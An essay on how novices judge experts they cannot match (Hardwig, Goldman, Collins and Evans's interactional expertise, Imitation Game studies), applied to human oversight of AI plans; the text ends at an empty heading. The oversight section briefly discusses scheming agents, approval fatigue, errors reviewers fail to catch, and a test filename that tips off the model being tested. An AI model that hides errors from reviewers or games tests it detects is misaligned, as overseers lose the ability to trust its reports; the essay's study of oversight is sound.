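# Interactional expertise and how novices judge experts they cannot match

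## Judging an expert who knows more than you do

People often have to decide whether to act on the advice of someone who knows far more than they do. Philosophers define a novice as someone who cannot settle a question in a field from their own knowledge, or does not trust themselves to, and they ask when a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another. Sociologists of science have approached the same problem through interactional expertise, a fluency in a field's technical language that outsiders gain by talking at length with its practitioners, without practising it themselves. Both approaches are now relevant to supervising artificial intelligence, where people must approve or reject proposals from systems that may know more than any human adviser.

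Urologists and radiation oncologists commonly disagree about how to treat a man whose cancer is confined to the prostate, with the urologist advising surgery and the radiation oncologist advising radiation. According to *Influence of Men's Personality and Social Support on Treatment Decision-Making*, each specialty has a recognised preference for its own treatment, and a study of 85,088 men with early-stage disease found a strong association between the type of specialist a man saw and the therapy he received. Some of that association could arise because men seek out the doctor who offers the treatment they already want. Patient choice cannot explain the results of the survey in *Radiotherapy after Radical Prostatectomy*, which asked both specialties about radiotherapy after prostate removal, using the same standard cases. Radiation oncologists were more likely to recommend it for every pathological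 finding in the survey, by 27 percentage points on average. The two groups mostly agreed about patients with several bad signs but disagreed about those with a single milder one.

Suppose the same man gives his records to an AI system, which returns a third plan, a sequence of drugs and scans that neither doctor would have proposed. Patients have begun to do something like this. Flinn (2026), in *Patients With Cancer Are Building AI Tools to Provide Second Opinions*, describes open-source tools without regulatory clearance that rank therapies against a tumour's genome, though caregivers so far use chatbots mainly for referrals, scheduling and forms. If both doctors reject the third plan, the man does not know whether it is bad or better than anything they know.

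### Blind trust

In Plato's *Charmides* (translated by W.R.M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates asks whether anyone but a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Critias has defined temperance as a "science of science", a knowledge of what one knows and does not know. Socrates grants for the sake of argument that such knowledge exists and asks what use it would be. He argues that to examine a doctor, one has to judge whether the doctor speaks truly about cases of health and disease and treats them rightly. That requires knowing medicine, so the examiner would also have to be a doctor. Someone with only the general science of knowledge could tell that the doctor knows something, but not that what the doctor knows is medicine.

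That conclusion holds only if the examiner knows nothing besides the science of science. Socrates allows that someone who has also learnt a subject may test what others know about it more reliably. His two main cases are the doctor and someone who knows no medicine. A person who has learnt a good deal of medicine but cannot practise it falls between them.

John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) starts from how much everyone believes on other people's word. Hardwig considers a layman, B, who believes a proposition p because an expert, A, believes it. B has not carried out the inquiry behind p and perhaps could never learn to. B cannot weigh A's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig holds that B's belief is still rational if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. B's reasons are about A and add nothing to the case for p itself. Hardwig argues that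 if we refused to call such beliefs rational, we would have to say that people become less rational as their culture learns more.

A layman can expose the more obvious quacks by asking the right questions, but to confirm a suspicion that his doctor is incompetent, he would generally have to know what doctors know. He can ask other physicians about the doctor, but this only lengthens the chain of trust, which has to end with someone who holds the evidence. According to Hardwig, a patient with conflicting medical opinions should not make his own diagnosis, even after reading up on his problem. If even the best experts disagree, he must suspend belief or choose on some nonrational basis. Hardwig allows one important exception to deference, which is that a layman may rationally refuse to go along with an expert who is biased, lying or covering for colleagues.

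Scientists are in much the same position as novices. Hardwig gives the example of a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it.

In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman quotes a second paper by Hardwig, from 1991, as saying that trust in experts must be "at least partially blind", and notes that Hardwig then drops the qualifier. Goldman objects to the word "blind" because a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons for thinking that the expert has good ones, or has better ones than a rival. Hardwig's 1985 formula already grants the first possibility, so the two are closer than the word suggests. They differ over experts who disagree with each other. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the event but can find out whether each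 witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asks whether a novice can judge between two intellectual experts in a similar way. He calls this the novice/two-expert problem and lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use, from the experts' arguments to their past records.

### What the expert has and the novice lacks

Goldman holds that an expert in a domain has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. A person could meet this standard among a badly misinformed public by avoiding a few common mistakes, so Goldman also requires the expert to have a substantial body of true beliefs. He admits that this threshold is vague. *What Do Experts Know* illustrates the difficulty with an undergraduate who has taken one chemistry course but is still not a chemistry expert. Goldman's definition also requires the skill to deal with new questions,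 which means knowing which part of this knowledge to use and how to use it, or which instrument or database to consult.

Hardwig leaves truth out of his definition because often nobody can say whose view is true. He defines an expert as someone who has carried out sustained, prolonged and systematic inquiry. The prostate patient could probably find out whether each of his doctors has done that, and both may well have. A novice wants an adviser who fits Goldman's definition but has a better chance of observing who fits Hardwig's. Goldman later moved to a third definition, in which an expert is someone with the capacity to help laypeople cognitively. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* calls this definition novice-oriented. By that standard, an adviser whose true answers no layperson could use would not be an expert.

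Goldman also separates primary from secondary questions. Primary questions are the ones a field exists to answer, such as whether radiation controls a particular cancer as well as surgery does. Secondary questions concern the evidence and arguments that bear on the primary ones, and what prominent researchers think of them, such as which trials compared the two treatments and who disputes the results. An expert in the strong sense knows a great deal about both. Goldman concedes that someone who has mastered only the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense, even if their answers to the primary ones are largely wrong. A diligent patient can hope to answer some secondary questions. But when an AI system has just invented a plan, there may be little secondary literature to study, and other AI systems may have written most of it.

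Even when an expert lays out the whole argument, the novice can check only some of it. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot verify it from personal knowledge. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and the novice may be able to check them. "I have done four hundred of these operations at this hospital" is exoteric, since the patient can ask the hospital. Most of the premises in an expert's argument are likely to be esoteric. The novice will also struggle to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion, which is often what the experts dispute.

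Statements can be esoteric in two ways. A statement is semantically esoteric if the novice does not know the words. "You have a high Gleason score and a positive margin" means nothing to most patients until someone explains that the tumour cells look very abnormal and that some of them reach the edge of the tissue the surgeon removed. A statement is epistemically esoteric if the novice understands it but cannot tell whether it is true, as when a patient is told that radiotherapy would lengthen his life. Teaching novices the vocabulary can help a lot with the first difficulty but does very little for the second.

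### What an overseer of AI has to do

An overseer is a person who must approve or reject what an AI system proposes. Some overseers help train models by saying which outputs they prefer. Developers use those judgments as a training signal, and *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that the judges' systematic errors can enter that signal. Other overseers supervise AI systems as they work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development as of August 2026. Leading means that the model completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues observe that this does not require the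 human to understand the output.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face one permission request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), from the research institute Data & Society, advises organisations to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and domain expertise to make intervention meaningful. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision and separates "expertise-limited verification" from limited attention. An overseer with enough time and attention may therefore still be unable to check an AI's plan. Rejecting every plan would not solve the problem either, since *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) measures effective oversight by how far it reduces harms, and counts the risks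 that human intervention introduces.

Research on scalable oversight tries to develop methods that let people supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The term's meaning has shifted. Bodkin and colleagues compare a definition from 2016, when the problem was how to make good use of limited human supervision in training, with one from 2022, when it was how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, in *Human-AI Complementarity*, call the same research "amplified oversight". Common methods give the weaker overseer more computing power or have several capable systems debate each other, but these might not scale to superhuman systems, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in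 production.

A superhuman plan, one that no human could produce or fully re-derive, makes Socrates' problem harder. A patient can ask another doctor about an ordinary doctor's advice, but no human is a fellow craftsman to the system that made the plan, so Hardwig's chain of trust ends with an AI system, either that one or a different one. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss using AI agents for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, and give reasons to expect the agents' errors to be harder to find than human errors. Training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Some mistakes will also be unlike human ones. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in a test file's name and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.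 AI systems that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, which makes a second opinion from one of them worth less than one from another doctor.

One proposal is to teach overseers enough of a field to discuss and assess a plan, though not enough to make one. Interactional expertise, if it works as its proponents think, would give them this level of knowledge, between novice and expert. Neither Hardwig nor Goldman considers quite this option. Hardwig warns his patient against reading up and then diagnosing himself. Goldman assumes that time, cost or ability will keep his novices from becoming experts, and asks what they can do while they remain novices.

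Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which come close to a practical version of this. Independent auditors choose a piece of AI-assisted research, and the people responsible for it must explain it aloud without AI help, as in a thesis defence. Together they must thoroughly understand its design, its implementation and the process behind it, and be familiar with the findings. They don't have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry already understands. If they fail, work on the contribution stops until they fix the problem. The argument for the audits is that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless". That may be right, but it doesn't settle how far an approval can be relied on when the overseer does understand the work.

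### Three different questions

An overseer might be able to follow a plan, meaning they can explain what each step does and why it is there. They might be able to tell a good plan from a bad one, or an honest adviser from a dishonest one. These three abilities are easy to confuse, but having one does not guarantee having another.

Understanding a plan is not enough to judge it. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves. Those physicists understood the theory as well as anyone could, yet many believed it until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon it. Conversely, a driver who has no idea what a carburettor does can judge a repair by whether the car still stalls. This method requires seeing the results before a mistake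 causes damage. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research lacks such results, because an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

An expert's honesty is also separate from the quality of the advice. The urologist and the radiation oncologist may both be sincere, and one of them may still be giving worse advice. Bowkis and colleagues assume AI agents that are not scheming, meaning that the agents do not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective, and still think these agents could produce compelling and catastrophically misleading safety assessments. A perfect lie detector would not catch these errors. It could also lead a patient to reject good advice, since a surgeon who hides a financial interest in an operation may still be right to recommend it.

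The adviser's honesty matters more when the overseer cannot test the advice. Hardwig noticed that a layman's charges of bias and bad faith carry far more weight than a colleague's, because colleagues can test the argument and will discover the bias. An overseer who has learned to follow a superhuman plan but still cannot grade it is in the layman's position in this respect.

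## Interactional expertise: learning a field by talking with its practitioners

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, introduced the idea of interactional expertise in 2002 as part of an argument about who should have a say in technical decisions. Sociologists of science had shown that people without scientific qualifications sometimes know things that scientists need. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans accept this but object that their colleagues had never said how far participation should extend. Collins recalls in *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (Physics Today, 2015) that some analysts had come to treat any contribution to a scientific debate as equally valid, and to defend vaccine scares as folk wisdom. Political decisions often can't wait for scientists to agree, so he and Evans wanted a way to recognise experts before anyone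 knows who is right.

### Five grades of specialist knowledge

Their book *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) grades what a person can know about a specialism. The lowest grade is beer-mat knowledge, the kind of fact a brewer might print on a coaster, useful in a pub quiz. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on the book, gives the example that knowing how a bishop moves does not make someone a chess player.

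Popular understanding, the next level, comes from serious journalism and popular books, according to *Spot the physicist*, Physics World's review of the book. A reader at this level may know that a gravitational wave is a ripple in space and time, and that a detector looks for one by comparing two long arms set at right angles. This is enough to follow what physicists agree on, but it doesn't help much when they disagree.

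Primary source knowledge comes from reading a field's research papers. The prostate patient would gain it by working through the trials that compared surgery with radiation. Papers contain far more than popular books do, but Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, points out that specialists ignore some published papers that look like the others in the same journal. The patient can't tell from the text which ones these are. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, also warn that a clear explanation of some science makes readers feel that they understand it when they don't.

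Interactional expertise is the next grade up. A sociologist who can argue with physicists about their detector but could not help build it is at this level. The highest grade is contributory expertise, the ability to practise a field and add to it, which does not require a degree. In their 2002 paper, Collins and Evans discuss the case of sheep farmers in Cumbria after fallout from Chernobyl reached Britain. The scientists who came to study the contamination lacked the farmers' knowledge of their sheep and land. Collins and Evans regard the farmers as the contributory experts, and think the scientists needed enough interactional expertise in sheep farming to take in what the farmers knew.

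### Tacit knowledge and practice language

Both of the highest grades depend on a specialist community's tacit knowledge, which its members have not written down and often could not. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015), in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*, summarise three kinds that Collins distinguishes. Relational tacit knowledge could be written down but has not been, such as the trick for solving a textbook problem that students pick up from a teaching assistant. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle, which a person can acquire by practising alone. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group and includes its sense of which problems matter and what would count as an answer. According to Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, nobody can acquire it without spending time in the group.

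A practice language is the way people talk about a particular set of practices, such as playing tennis or detecting gravitational waves. A fluent speaker has to know its vocabulary, and also which objections are serious and which insiders would find silly. People learn a practice language by socialisation, much as children learn their first language by living among people who speak it.

The theory starts from the philosopher Peter Winch's argument that a group's actions and concepts can only be understood together. One of his examples was that surgeons' behaviour in an operating theatre makes little sense to someone who lacks the idea of a germ. Collins and Evans depart from Winch by claiming that an individual can learn a group's concepts from its talk, without joining in what it does. They call this the separation principle.

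Collins defends the principle by looking at how scientists divide their work. On a large physics project, one person designs the suspensions that hold the mirrors and another analyses data. Each practises one or two narrow specialties and learns about the others by talking to the people who do them. A newcomer to the project takes up only one specialty, so Collins concludes that an outsider who only talks is not much worse off. He also noticed that the committees that make technical decisions talk in their meetings rather than do calculations or experiments. Peer reviewers and project managers also rely on talk to judge work they have not done themselves. Collins's *Language and Practice* (2011) goes further and argues that interactional expertise is everywhere, and that most gravitational-wave physicists know most of what they know about their field's practice through it. People who have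 the language and no practice at all are rare, and Collins calls such a person a "special interactional expert".

This argument probably understates the physicists' advantage. A suspension designer trained for years by doing calculations and experiments, and that may help with a colleague's data analysis in ways that conversation would not.

Fluency also does not guarantee expertise in Goldman's sense, because it does not require true beliefs. Collins holds that a person can be as much an expert in astrology as in astronomy. Someone who spent ten years among astrologers would learn to discuss horoscopes as astrologers do. Interactional expertise can give an outsider the practitioners' understanding of their subject, but it does not protect against mistakes they all share.

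### Collins among the physicists

Collins developed the idea partly from his own experience, which he describes in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2017). In 1972, as a doctoral student in sociology, he interviewed eight scientists in Britain and America about whether the physicist Joe Weber had detected gravitational waves, and he did another 14 interviews in 1975 and 1976. For about ten years from the mid-1990s, he went to nearly every conference and workshop the physicists held, and spent more time with them than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists. He talked physics with them over coffee and meals. He could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help to build the apparatus, but he came to think that he understood the field well enough to make reasonable technical judgements.

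*A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise* (Plaisance and Kennedy, 2014) brings together passages from *Rethinking Expertise* that describe how an outsider's relationship with practitioners develops. The outsider begins with interview questions, moves on to discussion and ends up having ordinary conversations. Practitioners become happy to talk about their work and start to take the outsider's criticisms seriously. Eventually they want to hear what the outsider knows, because he can tell them what other scientists are thinking and doing.

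*A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016) describes one such exchange. Collins visited TAMA, a fairly small detector in Tokyo that had unexplained noise. Many people blamed light scattering off the inside of the beam tube. His host said they were wrong, because shaking the tube didn't affect the output. Collins later met Gary Sanders, the project manager of the much larger American detector LIGO, who believed the scattered-light explanation. Collins told him about the shaking, and Sanders changed his mind. Collins no longer remembers whether he shook the tube himself, and he argues that it doesn't matter, since Sanders certainly hadn't. Collins got the argument from his host, but he had to understand it well enough to see that it answered Sanders.

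Collins had to do more for himself in 2000, in a heated argument with LIGO's director, Barry Barish, which Collins and Evans reproduce. Collins took up the case of a disaffected LIGO scientist, Bob Spero, who wanted more research on noise before the team built its big detectors. Barish answered that a 40-metre prototype had already brought the noise down to the level they needed, and that the extra length of the new 4-kilometre detectors would supply the remaining factor of a hundred in sensitivity. In his notes on the transcript, Collins stops at this point and asks readers to work out what he should say next. He tells them that if they can't, they have less interactional expertise than he does, however well they think they have followed.

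Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique for getting more light into the instrument. It had not, and Barish explained that the big detectors would need it. Collins then asked whether the new configuration could add noise of its own. Barish said "Of course," but called this technical noise, which takes hard and boring work to remove, and not fundamental noise. So Collins had found a real gap in an argument that looked decisive, though Barish did not think it was serious.

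Collins did not claim that this entitled him to decide. He wrote in 2004 that interactional expertise is hardly ever a sufficient basis for such judgements. Barish had to act on his judgement and take responsibility for it, whereas Collins wrote of himself that "nothing turns on what I think". Collins and Evans call these reasons sociological rather than epistemological, meaning that they concern Collins's position and not what he knew. An overseer would be in a different position, because the overseer's approval decides whether a plan goes ahead.

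### Whether understanding needs a body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that computers could not have human-like intelligence without bodies to move around in. Doug Lenat, an AI researcher, replied with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. Madeleine was blind and had been severely disabled from birth, yet she had learned to speak fluently through conversation. Collins agreed with Lenat about Madeleine but still denied that computers could be intelligent, arguing that nobody can socialise them.

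Dreyfus and another philosopher, Evan Selinger, answered that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back, and that she could extrapolate from what she felt to things she could not do. In their published exchange with Collins, *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), Selinger grants that Collins's evidence about learning through language is valuable, so the two differ mainly over how much it proves. Collins replies that even if some kind of body is necessary, Madeleine's case suggests that very little of one is enough.

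Collins's main reply is that a group's language depends on its members' bodies and activities, but an individual can learn that language without sharing them. He agrees with Wittgenstein that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it, because lions as a group have lions' bodies and interests. Their knees don't bend as ours do, so they would not talk about chairs as we do. But he argues that a lion cub able to hold a conversation, if raised among people, would learn to recognise a chair without ever being able to sit on one. Similarly, there would be no tennis language if nobody played tennis, but Collins claims that someone who had been blind and in a wheelchair from birth could, in principle, come to understand the game as well as a lifelong player by talking with players at great length.

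Collins and Evans generalise this into the "strong interactional hypothesis", which holds that a person with as much interactional expertise as possible would be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They call it a bold conjecture and say they did not really believe it when they began testing it on blind people, whose success at passing as sighted surprised them.

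Madeleine's case is weak support for the claim. Collins and Evans concede that Sacks is not a reliable source here, because he was writing for a different purpose. Collins also accepts that a severe impairment from birth may keep part of the brain from developing, and suggests limiting the claims to people who have been unable to do something since early in life rather than since birth. That would seem to rule out both Madeleine and the tennis fan.

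### How much contact, and of what kind

Mads Goddiksen argued in 2014 that people can learn a field's language without contact with leading researchers. Science students learn much of it on courses, often from teaching assistants, and Goddiksen saw "no principled reason" why a basic interactional expertise could not come from reading primary sources alone. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte agree that learners go through a stage where they can partly follow experts who are willing to make an effort for them, but object that learners at this stage will often be wrong about which papers are relevant or out of date. Collins and Evans add that a teaching assistant may be fluent only in science as it is taught in classrooms, and not in frontier research.

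AI language models weaken these replies. In 2015 Collins told Physics Today that computers handled speech badly because they "are not proper members of societies", and a year later he called fluent speech by computers a distant dream. Models have since become fluent in many technical fields, largely by training on written text. They train on far more text than anyone could read, and much of it is informal conversation, so a person with a stack of journals could not expect the same result. But their fluency makes it harder to argue that writing cannot convey a field's language at all.

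Plaisance and Kennedy think that Collins and Evans have made the concept too narrow by relying on a test in which an outsider tries to pass as a practitioner. Such a test favours people who sound like the existing experts. Their example is AIDS activists who learned the language of medical research and won changes to how researchers tested drugs. The researchers assumed that a drug had to be proved safe before doctors could prescribe it. The activists pointed out that for patients with a fatal disease and no other effective treatment, a drug with serious side effects could do less harm than no drug. Plaisance and Kennedy doubt that the activists would have passed as medical researchers, since they were so critical of the medical establishment and may have talked differently. They prefer the 2002 definition, which required only enough expertise to "interact interestingly" with practitioners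 and analyse their field sociologically. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, had already suggested that a conversation can prove someone's interactional expertise if it leads both sides to re-examine their assumptions.

Collins and Evans reply that they never made passing the test a requirement, and they call the looser version "interactional expertise lite". They worry about people who wrongly believe they speak the language. Their example is the parents who blamed the MMR vaccine for their children's autism. These parents had strong views and a great deal at stake, but had not spent time among the researchers. Collins and Evans would ask how long someone has been immersed in the specialists' conversation. For a fieldworker this might be a year or two, and for Collins it was about ten years.

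Collins and Evans have the stronger argument when the aim is to decide whose technical judgement to rely on, because an interesting conversation is poor evidence that someone understands the subject. But the activists show that an outsider can improve a decision by questioning something practitioners take for granted. It is unclear how much their fluency helped them. Steven Epstein, whose study of the activists both sides cite, thinks it mattered less than Collins and Evans suppose.

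*Developing a theoretical scaffolding for interactional competence* proposes a level below interactional expertise for humanities scholars who work alongside laboratory scientists. They learn enough to hold a conversation and ask useful questions about ethics and society, without aiming at fluency. A training course for overseers might well produce something closer to this level, since few employers would pay for ten years of conferences. An overseer may also have to learn the language of more than one specialty. A reviewer of *Rethinking Expertise* in *American Scientist* objects that its scheme works less well when several specialties compete than when one is clearly relevant. The prostate patient would have to choose between spending his time with urologists and with radiation oncologists, and each group would teach him to talk about his cancer in its own way.

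In a 2016 paper, Rodrigo Ribeiro, a former doctoral student of Collins and Evans, and his co-author Lima criticize the concept of interactional expertise. They hold that deep understanding has to rest on practice, and complain that there is "not a single example" of someone who acquired this expertise through talk alone; Collins himself had visited all the gravitational-wave detectors. Ribeiro and Lima distinguish learners who only talk with practitioners, those who also see the work (which they call physical contiguity), and those who do it. They argue that the kind of immersion determines how much a learner can understand. Their evidence includes trainees who found it helpful to visit their future workplace.

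Collins and Evans answer that seeing the work can help but is not necessary. A tourist at a gravitational-wave detector sees concrete covers, long insulated tubes and screens full of displays, and learns nothing about what the measurements mean. They also mention that Francis Halzen, the director of IceCube, a neutrino detector in the ice at the South Pole, had never been there. When Collins telephoned him, he learned that Halzen had often visited the laboratory near his university where engineers were building the components, though Halzen said he went to talk to the engineers and not to be near the equipment. Collins and Evans admit that this story may not be decisive. Halzen is also a physicist, so he has done more than talk. Their experiments with blind people are better evidence, because a blind person cannot learn by watching.

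Neither side can easily settle whether talk is enough in principle because, as Collins and Evans acknowledge, someone who fails a fluency test may not have had enough conversation, and someone who passes may have learned partly by watching. For anyone designing a course, Ribeiro and Lima's advice holds either way. Even *Language and Practice* accepts that people usually learn a practice language by being close to the work, and that they get close to it by contributing. Overseers would therefore probably learn faster if they did some of the work themselves.

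### Keeping up with a changing language

Practitioners create a practice language by doing new things and talking about them, so people who only speak the language depend on practitioners. This is why Collins and Evans call interactional expertise "parasitical". They expect a person's command of the language to atrophy or become distorted without regular contact with practitioners, though they say this still needs testing. If their theory is right, a field in which humans no longer did the work would have no humans to keep its language up to date.

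Collins's own experience is the best evidence that fluency fades. After the mid-2000s he saw less of the physicists, and in the years before 2015 he went to only about one meeting a year. In 2015 he and several physicists answered a set of technical questions, and he marked all the answers without knowing who had written them. One question asked what kinds of noise a detector would avoid by being underground. Collins believed the main reason for building underground was that wind changes the density of the air, and so changes its gravitational pull on the mirrors. Even a shallow tunnel would deal with that. He thought the physicists' answers were wrong and gave them low marks. After many inquiries he learned that his answer had been correct ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that the effect of the air was small and that tiny seismic ripples in the earth's surface were the serious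 problem. Collins thinks a short conversation would have brought him up to date on technical points like this one, but he had little reason to start one while he believed the physicists were wrong.

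## Imitation Games: testing whether a fluent outsider understands

The questions that caught Collins out in 2015 were part of an Imitation Game, a test in which a judge from a group questions a real member and a pretender and tries to tell them apart. The name comes from a parlour game in which a man and a woman, both hidden, answer written questions while one of them poses as the other sex. Alan Turing based his 1950 test of machine intelligence on the same game. Collins and Evans recall that Collins ran versions of it in the late 1980s, when he tried and failed to show that women were better than men at spotting men who posed as women. The two began using it to test interactional expertise in 2004. If talk alone can give an outsider a practitioner's understanding, an outsider who has talked enough should answer a practitioner's questions as convincingly as another practitioner, and the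 judge should have to guess.

### How a game works

Three people sit at separate computers. The judge belongs to the group whose knowledge is under test and makes up the questions. A second member answers naturally, and the pretender poses as a member. The judge sees both answers to each question, asks as many questions as seem necessary (usually six to eight), and then says which player is the pretender. Reisz (2011), in *Imitation of life*, adds that judges explain their choice, and that the researchers record how certain the judges are and how many questions they needed.

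The Cardiff researchers run their games in pairs. In the identify condition, the pretenders have had little contact with the judge's group, so the judge should find them out. In the chance condition, the pretenders have spent their lives among the judge's group, so the judge should do no better than random guessing. Because a random guess is right half the time, one game is weak evidence, and the researchers combine the guesses from many games into a score called the identification ratio. According to Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016), at the start of a large European study in 2011 they were still working out how many games they needed for the ratio to stay stable when they repeated a study in the same place. Collins and Evans stress that such scores compare groups and do not certify any individual.

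### Colour, pitch and sight

*Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes the first experiments, which used colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch, who can name a musical note on hearing it. Colour-blind people hear others talk about colour all their lives, while people with normal colour vision seldom hear much about being colour-blind. People with perfect pitch are likewise surrounded by people who lack it. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* quotes an interview in which Collins says that judges could not distinguish colour-blind players from those who saw colour normally. Across the experiments, Collins and colleagues found that players passed as members of a group if they were well socialised in its language and gave themselves away if they were not.

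The later experiments on blindness, reported in Collins and Evans's *Quantifying the Tacit* (2014), followed the same logic. Blind people talk with sighted people every day, but few sighted people spend much time talking with blind people. Collins reports a difference of 86% to 13% in favour of blind people passing as sighted, based on small numbers of players. One sighted judge asked how accurately a person could tell whether a tennis ball had touched the line or landed a millimetre or two outside it. The blind pretender answered that players are rarely level with the line, and that even a line judge could not see a one-millimetre gap. Collins and Evans explain that they had told judges to ask only about adult life, and that the blind players had lost their sight too early in childhood to have learned about tennis or millimetres by looking.

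The answer is good, but it may not have required a lifetime of talk about seeing. A blind person can feel how small a millimetre is and work out where a player stands. The test therefore depends heavily on which questions the judges ask. Ribeiro and Lima, the critics who hold that deep understanding rests on practice, objected that the game measures the judges more than the pretenders. Colour-blind people know that others wrongly assume they read traffic lights by the position of the lamps, so a colour-blind judge can ask about traffic lights and see whether the pretender makes that mistake. Judges with normal vision struggle to find an equally good question because they have never had to think about what sets them apart.

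Collins and Evans now accept that all three players affect the result. They reply that the colour-blind judge's knowledge of what other people believe is interactional expertise, and that a pretender still has to produce plausible answers even when the questions are poor. Both replies are fair, but the judges are blind in one condition and sighted in the other, so the gap between 86% and 13% could still come partly from better pretending and partly from worse questioning.

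Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, ran a version of the test in which the judges asked no questions. They had eight blind and eight sighted people describe, step by step, how they would cross a street at traffic lights, once truthfully and once while posing as a member of the other group. They then presented the 32 descriptions one at a time to 221 new people, who judged whether each was genuine. These judges were blind people, sighted people with little contact with blind people, and sighted orientation-and-mobility specialists, who train blind people to get around and had done so for 13 years on average.

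Arsal and colleagues scored the judges with a measure from signal-detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of genuine descriptions that a judge accepts as genuine, F is the share of fakes that the judge accepts as genuine, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. A judge who accepts genuine and fake descriptions equally often scores zero, however trusting or suspicious. One who accepts 68% of the genuine descriptions and 32% of the fakes scores about 0.94.

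| Judges | Telling blind people from sighted people posing as blind | Telling sighted people from blind people posing as sighted |
|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 39 mobility specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 136 other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

The blind judges scored highest at spotting people who posed as blind, and the ordinary sighted judges scored highest at spotting people who posed as sighted. Only the blind judges' 0.24 was too low to rule out guessing. The sighted judges' 0.67 means they could tell blind pretenders from sighted people, which contradicts the Cardiff result. Arsal and colleagues suggest that Dreyfus may have been right about the body, since sighted people can close their eyes but people blind from birth have never seen. Seven of their eight blind performers had been blind from birth, unlike the Cardiff players.

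The two results may be closer than they look. A score of 0.67 corresponds to being right about 63% of the time, and a small experiment could easily miss an advantage of that size. Arsal and colleagues also point out that some of the Cardiff players took more than one role, while the analysis treated every game as independent. Their own study has a weakness that could have inflated judges' scores. Genuine accounts by blind people averaged 338 words and the sighted imitations 184, so a judge could have done fairly well in that half of the test by trusting the longer ones.

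The specialists' score is the most relevant one for training judges. After years of professional contact with blind people, they scored between the other two groups, and their lead over ordinary sighted people was small enough to be due to chance. Arsal and colleagues did not test whether the specialists could pass as blind, so the specialists may have known a great deal about their clients' mobility without being fluent in how blind people talk about it.

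### Collins passes as a physicist

Blindness is an unusual case because nobody can choose to acquire the lifelong exposure that blind people have to sighted talk. Collins's own test came closer to what a deliberate learner might achieve. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field, through an intermediary who concealed their addresses. *Another hoax in physics?* (Rivelles, 2006) reproduces one of the questions, which was whether a radio wave could have the same effect as a gravitational wave on a detector whose end mirrors carried equal and opposite electric charges. To answer, a person has to understand what the detector measures and picture what the radio wave would do to the mirrors.

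The answers went to nine more gravitational-wave physicists, who knew that Collins was one of the two authors. Seven could not tell which one he was, and two picked him as the physicist. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) presented this as a sociologist fooling a panel, but Collins objects to calling it a hoax, since he was demonstrating what he understood.

The seven undecided judges are stronger evidence than the two who chose Collins, because two judges guessing at random would both choose him a quarter of the time. Collins was also compared with only one physicist, whose answers may have been better or worse than those of colleagues.

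The organisers also barred personal questions, such as who had supervised his doctorate, and an editor removed obvious signs of style. These rules are reasonable because they stop judges from identifying a person by biography instead of understanding. The ban on mathematics is harder to defend. Collins and Evans argued that committees and referees work by talking, and that many physicists hardly need mathematics. But an experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the reviewer for Physics World that mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer added that a physicist from another field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who could pass the test, because experience with data and instruments would matter more than knowing what specialists consider important.

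### The second test

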